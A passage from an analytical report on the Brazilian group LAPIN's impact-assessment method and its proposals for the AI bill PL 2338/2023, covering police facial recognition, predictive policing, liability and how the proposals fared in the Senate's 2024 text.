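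The city might also have trouble finding a supervisor. Lemos and colleagues want a central AI regulator to do the job or, failing that, the authority for the sector. The ANPD is the obvious candidate, and a law of February 2026 made it a permanent regulatory agency with technical and financial autonomy. But it has little power over policing. The same law, according to the ANPD, attaches it to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, which has promoted police facial recognition. Even if the ANPD advised against the network, the city could probably go ahead with it.

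**Step 8** is documentation and publication. The assessor records the answers to the first seven steps, and the organisation then decides whether to publish a summary that protects confidential information. Lemos and colleagues recommend publishing one. If the city wrote only that its software correctly ignores 99.9 per cent of people who aren't wanted, the summary would be accurate but very misleading. Residents would need to know how many alerts the software raised, how many were wrong, and how many led to a stop.

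### Does the method work?

Lemos and colleagues built the method from a review of the literature and existing models, and they report no trial of the eight steps on a real system. Their evidence that impact assessments help comes from Open Loop, a Facebook-backed programme in which, they write, all ten companies became better at identifying and reducing risks. For this they cite a paper by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate backing, rather than Open Loop's own results. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't tell us much about how the method would work in a Brazilian city, because the participants were companies that had agreed to take part and they used a different method. A useful trial would have two teams assess the same system separately to see whether they reached similar conclusions. It could then compare the harms they predicted with what happened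 after launch.

LAPIN also wrote the method mainly for companies. This is a little odd, because algorithmic impact assessments became popular with a 2018 proposal for government agencies by the American institute AI Now, and LAPIN's own surveys had found many problems in government. Most of the steps also apply to a public body, but the main incentives that Lemos and colleagues offer, such as a better reputation and a competitive advantage, matter much less to a police department, which has no competitors.

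The method's most serious weakness is that organisations assess themselves. A city that has already paid for its cameras has a strong incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable. Lemos and colleagues recommend a multidisciplinary team, independent experts and outside participation, all of which would help. But the organisation picks the experts and can refuse outside participation, so the method works best for organisations that already want an honest assessment. Someone with the power to reject bad assessments would have to check those of other organisations.

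Cost is a more manageable problem. Lemos and colleagues argue that an assessment shouldn't be seen as an administrative burden, because changing a system at the design stage is much cheaper than fixing it later. They accept that small companies may lack specialists and money for consultants, and would let them scale the assessment to their size and the technology's impact, provided they keep its core. That seems reasonable, though they don't estimate what an assessment would cost.

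The method's main protection against box-ticking is repeating the assessment, but this is less convincing because a team can easily copy last year's answers. The method has no required tests and no maximum error rate, so a careless assessment can look much like a careful one. Requiring arithmetic like that in the camera example would be a simple improvement, because a wrong number is easier to spot than a vague paragraph.

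On trade secrets, Lemos and colleagues propose publishing a summary, or just the conclusion, with enough information for readers to understand the risks. This is a fair compromise for source code, but a much weaker one for accuracy figures like those SERPRO withheld from LAPIN. A false alert rate reveals almost nothing about how the software works, and outsiders cannot redo the risk and proportionality steps without it.

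## LAPIN's proposals for the AI bill PL 2338/2023

LAPIN's method for impact assessment works only if organisations choose to use it honestly. A law could make assessments compulsory and have a regulator check them, and PL 2338/2023 is the Brazilian bill most likely to do both.

### How the bill reached the Chamber

An earlier bill, PL 21/2020, consisted mostly of principles. The Chamber of Deputies passed it under an urgent procedure in September 2021, and LAPIN published a critical note on it around the same time. LAPIN repeated its objections in an August 2023 technical note on the newer bill, which Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) wrote for the CDR. Azevedo is LAPIN's executive director, who usually goes by Cynthia Picolo.

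They object that PL 21/2020 had no impact assessment and no ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. The bill also based liability on fault, so people harmed by an AI system would have had to prove that whoever built or ran it had done something wrong, which is hard when even the developers may not be able to explain the system's behaviour.

In February 2022 the Senate set up a commission of 18 jurists to draft a better bill. The commission held public hearings and delivered its draft that December. Azevedo and colleagues credit it with moving the debate beyond principles but criticise its lack of racial diversity and regional representation. Rodrigo Pacheco, then Senate president, introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Senate approved a rewritten version on 10 December 2024, shelved PL 21/2020 and six other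 bills, and sent the new text to the Chamber in March 2025.

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, which had a session on it scheduled for the first week of September 2025, according to *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), a newsletter from the electronics industry association Abinee. Pablo Nunes of CESeC presented his count of police facial recognition projects to the Chamber that year.

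Progress since then has been slow. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, hadn't finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and Motta wanted to talk first to the Senate, which has to consider any changes the Chamber makes. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). At that point the bill had passed one house and was not yet law.

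### What LAPIN wanted to change

Azevedo and colleagues backed the bill because it both placed heavier duties on riskier systems and gave rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk. They still proposed dozens of changes.

Some of LAPIN's proposals were mostly symbolic. It wanted to add the protection of children, older people, disabled people and other vulnerable groups to the bill's list of foundations. It also wanted the law to presume that an individual facing an automated decision is the weaker party, while a company would have to show that it was the weaker party. Courts could use this presumption to interpret other articles, but it would not give anyone a specific remedy on its own.

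LAPIN also proposed small changes in wording that would have large effects. Article 7 of the 2023 bill entitled people to information before "contracting or using" an AI system, which leaves out a passenger scanned by a station camera. LAPIN's version would cover that passenger because it would also inform people whenever they interact with a system or it processes their personal data. In article 5, LAPIN added the word "review" to the right to human involvement in decisions, partly to connect that right with article 20 of the LGPD, which no longer guarantees that a human carries out the review.

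LAPIN's surveys had shown how little public bodies disclose, and the note has a direct answer. Every public body using AI would have to publish, without being asked:

- what the system does, its risks and the data it uses
- who supplied it, how the body acquired it and what it cost
- who can access the personal data
- how much energy it has used
- how people can contest its use
- the full impact assessment, if the system is high-risk

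This list would have answered many of the questions in LAPIN's information requests. It would also show whether an impact assessment existed, which the 2024 transparency survey often couldn't establish. The list doesn't include error rates. Article 7 covers accuracy, but as information for the people affected rather than something a public body has to post on its website.

The note is less clear about trade secrets. LAPIN's draft lets the regulator audit a system "regardless of industrial secrecy", but a later paragraph allows access to secrets only when strictly necessary and when there is a well-founded suspicion that someone has broken the law. A regulator may struggle to form that suspicion without first seeing the information. The draft would also let the regulator accredit research institutions to see audit data. This could bring in expertise that the state lacks, though organisations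 like LAPIN might apply, so LAPIN could have an interest in the proposal.

The 2023 bill provided only that the executive would designate a regulator. Azevedo and colleagues wanted the law to guarantee the regulator's functional, administrative and financial autonomy, and they didn't object to giving the ANPD the job if it got more powers, money and staff. The argument for autonomy is sound, since the regulator would have to supervise ministries. But LAPIN had an interest in which body was chosen, because one of its co-founders worked at the ANPD.

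For generative AI, which had become popular only months earlier, LAPIN asked that regulators and research centres have access to training data. It suggested considering compulsory watermarks, but admitted that people can get around them. Developers would also have to report the number, working conditions and pay of the workers they used to label data and moderate content. LAPIN limited this proposal to disclosure because it conceded that the AI bill may be the wrong place to regulate that work.

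### Police use of biometrics

The bill regulates two classes of AI systems, high risk (allowed with extra duties) and excessive risk (prohibited). LAPIN disagreed with the 2023 text mostly about which class police technology belonged in.

Article 15 of that text let the police use continuous, remote biometric identification in public spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it. They could use it only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, find victims or missing people, or deal with a crime in progress. LAPIN wanted to delete the article and prohibit "biometric identification systems for public security activities", both live and retrospective.

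Azevedo and colleagues make a general case for a ban and also cite a police trial in Wales, where more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. The trial shows that false alerts can outnumber correct ones in practice, but not that the software was unusually bad, because the share of false alerts was about the same as in the hypothetical camera network.

They also argue that part of article 15 was unconstitutional. The Constitution lets anyone arrest a person caught committing a crime without a court order, yet article 15 required a judge's authorisation for the cameras even then. This argument is mistaken because the judge's permission would concern only the use of face matching, and an officer could still arrest a robber on the spot. The real problem was that the robbery would usually be over before a judge could answer.

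LAPIN's arguments supported a much narrower replacement article than the one it proposed. The note's summary calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, but the article mentions neither faces nor public spaces. Read literally, it could stop the police from using AI to match a fingerprint from a murder scene, which involves no mass surveillance. It would also rule out using cameras to search for a missing child. A ban on live facial identification in public places would have fitted the evidence better.

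LAPIN also wanted to prohibit two kinds of predictive policing software that the 2023 bill classed as high-risk. One scores a person's likelihood of offending, and the other searches large data sets for patterns in crimes. LAPIN argued that listing them as high-risk would legitimise them. The argument is strong for scoring individuals, because past police data partly reflect whom the police chose to watch. But the other prohibition covers any "analytical study of crimes" involving individuals, which might include tracing a money-laundering network through bank transfers. The note doesn't discuss such cases.

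### Who pays for the damage

Under PL 21/2020, a pedestrian hit by a driverless car would have had to prove fault. The 2023 bill classed autonomous vehicles as high-risk when they could injure people, and made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable even without fault (strict liability). For other systems it presumed fault, so the company would have to prove that it had been careful.

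Azevedo and colleagues call this an advance but doubt that it was necessary, because Brazil's Civil Code already imposes strict liability on inherently risky activities. They worry that the bill would make fault the normal rule for AI and strict liability the exception. They also object that each company would be liable only to the extent that it contributed to the damage. The pedestrian might then have to work out how much of the accident was due to the carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator.

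That last objection is persuasive, and a simple fix would be to let the victim claim the full amount from any one of the companies, which could then divide the cost among themselves. LAPIN offered no replacement wording on liability, although it rewrote many other articles line by line.

### The Senate hearing

Picolo spoke by video to the Senate's temporary committee on AI on 26 October 2023. In her ten minutes she covered the environment, work, cultural diversity and the regulator, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She didn't mention LAPIN's proposed ban on police facial recognition.

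The August note called for companies to disclose the energy and water their systems use. Picolo went further and wanted the regulator to be able to limit that use. LAPIN's later submission on data centres continues in this direction with absolute caps. Picolo also told senators that training a large model emits almost five times as much carbon dioxide as an average car does in its lifetime. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary training, because it comes from a 2019 estimate for an automated search through many model designs.

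Picolo also wanted workers to help set the parameters of the algorithms that manage them, such as Uber's, and wanted the law to protect Indigenous languages, of which Brazil has about 274. She argued for a central body to coordinate the existing regulators of each sector without taking over their powers. Senator Marcos Pontes, who was chairing, had just argued that no single agency could understand every sector and had proposed a council of sector regulators instead. Both proposals leave most of the supervision to specialists, but they differ on who decides when the specialists disagree.

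Several other speakers thought the bill would cost too much. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the council that oversees Brazil's prosecutors, asked whether small companies that already pay high taxes could cope with so many rules. He also wondered whether lawmakers should wait for harm to occur first. Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, a competition law institute, said the bill gave people the same rights against every system, with no guidance on how to adjust those rights to each system's risk.

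The 2023 text already let the regulator set easier terms for small firms and start-ups, and LAPIN's version kept that provision, which partly answers Badaró's concern about cost. The case against waiting is that police had already detained people because of mistaken face matches. However, some of LAPIN's additions would raise small firms' costs. Its environmental article would require everyone who supplies or operates AI, including small users, to document the energy and water used in training. A bakery that uses a foreign company's chatbot to answer customers has no way of knowing those figures.

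Adriana Rollo of the International Association of Artificial Intelligence objected on behalf of innovators. She described a Brazilian start-up whose software reads medical reports so that women with breast cancer can start treatment sooner. The 2023 bill would have classified the software as high-risk only because it was used in healthcare. Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, said the bill regulated through fear. She wanted courts to use much more AI, partly because it could help get prisoners released on the day their sentences ended.

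Picolo, who spoke before both of them, said that creating opportunities is a job for public policy rather than for this law, and that the bill already provided for regulatory sandboxes. Sandboxes wouldn't resolve the cancer example, because they help a company test a product but don't reduce its duties afterwards. A better reply is that high-risk systems would remain legal, and that Rollo was wrong to call the software risk-free. If the software misses an urgent report, that patient may wait longer than she would have without it. An assessment could catch this, although a list covering all of healthcare was clearly too wide.

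The public security argument is harder for LAPIN to answer. LAPIN's ban would have prohibited every identification of a fugitive that Smart Sampa has made. Azevedo and colleagues reply that training and human supervision can't offset the technology's capacity to discriminate, and they appeal to the precautionary principle. That principle is more persuasive when nobody has measured the errors. As cities publish better figures, supporters of a ban will have to rely more on objections that don't depend on errors, such as the effect on protests.

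### What the Senate accepted

Ribeiro's report was unfinished in June 2026, so the Chamber had no settled version to compare with LAPIN's proposals. The proposals can be compared with the Senate's text of December 2024.

| Subject | LAPIN's proposal | 2023 bill | Senate text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial identification by police | Ban, live and retrospective | Allowed in three situations, with a specific federal law and a court order | Live use in public banned, with broad exceptions | Mostly rejected |
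| Predicting crime | Ban scoring of individuals and analysis of crime data | Both high-risk | Scoring banned, analysis high-risk | Partly adopted |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies publish it in full for high-risk systems | Compulsory for high-risk systems, conclusions public | Much the same as in 2023 | Duty kept, full publication rejected |
| Regulator | Autonomous, possibly the ANPD | Executive chooses | ANPD coordinates the sector regulators | Mostly adopted |
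| Liability | Doubts about a special regime, no new wording | Strict for high risk, presumed fault for the rest | Existing civil and consumer law, with help for victims on proof | Close to LAPIN's view |

The exceptions in the Senate's text weaken the apparent partial success in the first row. The text allows live facial identification to carry out arrest warrants, recapture fugitives, find missing people and respond to some crimes in progress. It also allows live identification in criminal investigations if a judge agrees and other evidence is insufficient. The exception for warrants covers most of what Smart Sampa does and applies however minor the matter, so the cameras could still be used to find people who owe child support. Under the 2023 text, Smart Sampa would probably have had to stop matching faces until Congress passed a specific law. LAPIN asked the Senate to delete article 15,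 but the Senate replaced it with a weaker rule.

The Senate changed impact assessment much less. It kept assessments compulsory for high-risk systems, an idea missing from PL 21/2020. But trade secrets can be withheld from the published conclusions, and a public body could still publish a reassuring summary without the numbers outsiders need to check it. The Senate also narrowed the high-risk class. Health software, for example, now counts as high-risk only if it poses a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity. This largely meets Rollo's objection, and it also means fewer compulsory assessments.

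The Senate's liability rules are awkward for LAPIN. The Senate dropped the special regime that Azevedo and colleagues had questioned and left most cases to the Civil Code and consumer law. Judges must shift the burden of proof when the way a system works makes a claim too hard for the victim to prove, but victims of high-risk systems lost the automatic strict liability in the 2023 text. The pedestrian would probably still win under existing law, but someone wrongly rejected by recruitment software might have a harder case than under the 2023 text.

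The Senate followed some of LAPIN's smaller proposals. It prohibited autonomous weapons, as LAPIN wanted. LAPIN also wanted a ban on emotion recognition, but the Senate classed it as high-risk. The Senate also replaced the 2023 bill's "supplier" and "operator" with developers, distributors and those who apply a system, which is close to what LAPIN suggested.

None of these matches proves that LAPIN changed a senator's mind. Rollo also asked the Senate to treat developers separately, though her aim was to spare them liability for what others did with their systems. LAPIN's presumption that individuals are vulnerable drew on work by IP.rec, a research institute in Recife. The European Parliament had voted to ban predictive policing three months before LAPIN's note. Senado Federal lists 14 public hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, with about 100 speaking slots. Picolo had one slot and a researcher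 from the CDR had another, so LAPIN's ideas may also have reached senators through the coalition. Showing that any article changed because of LAPIN would require evidence from inside the process, such as an amendment that copied its wording or a senator's aide who remembered using the note.
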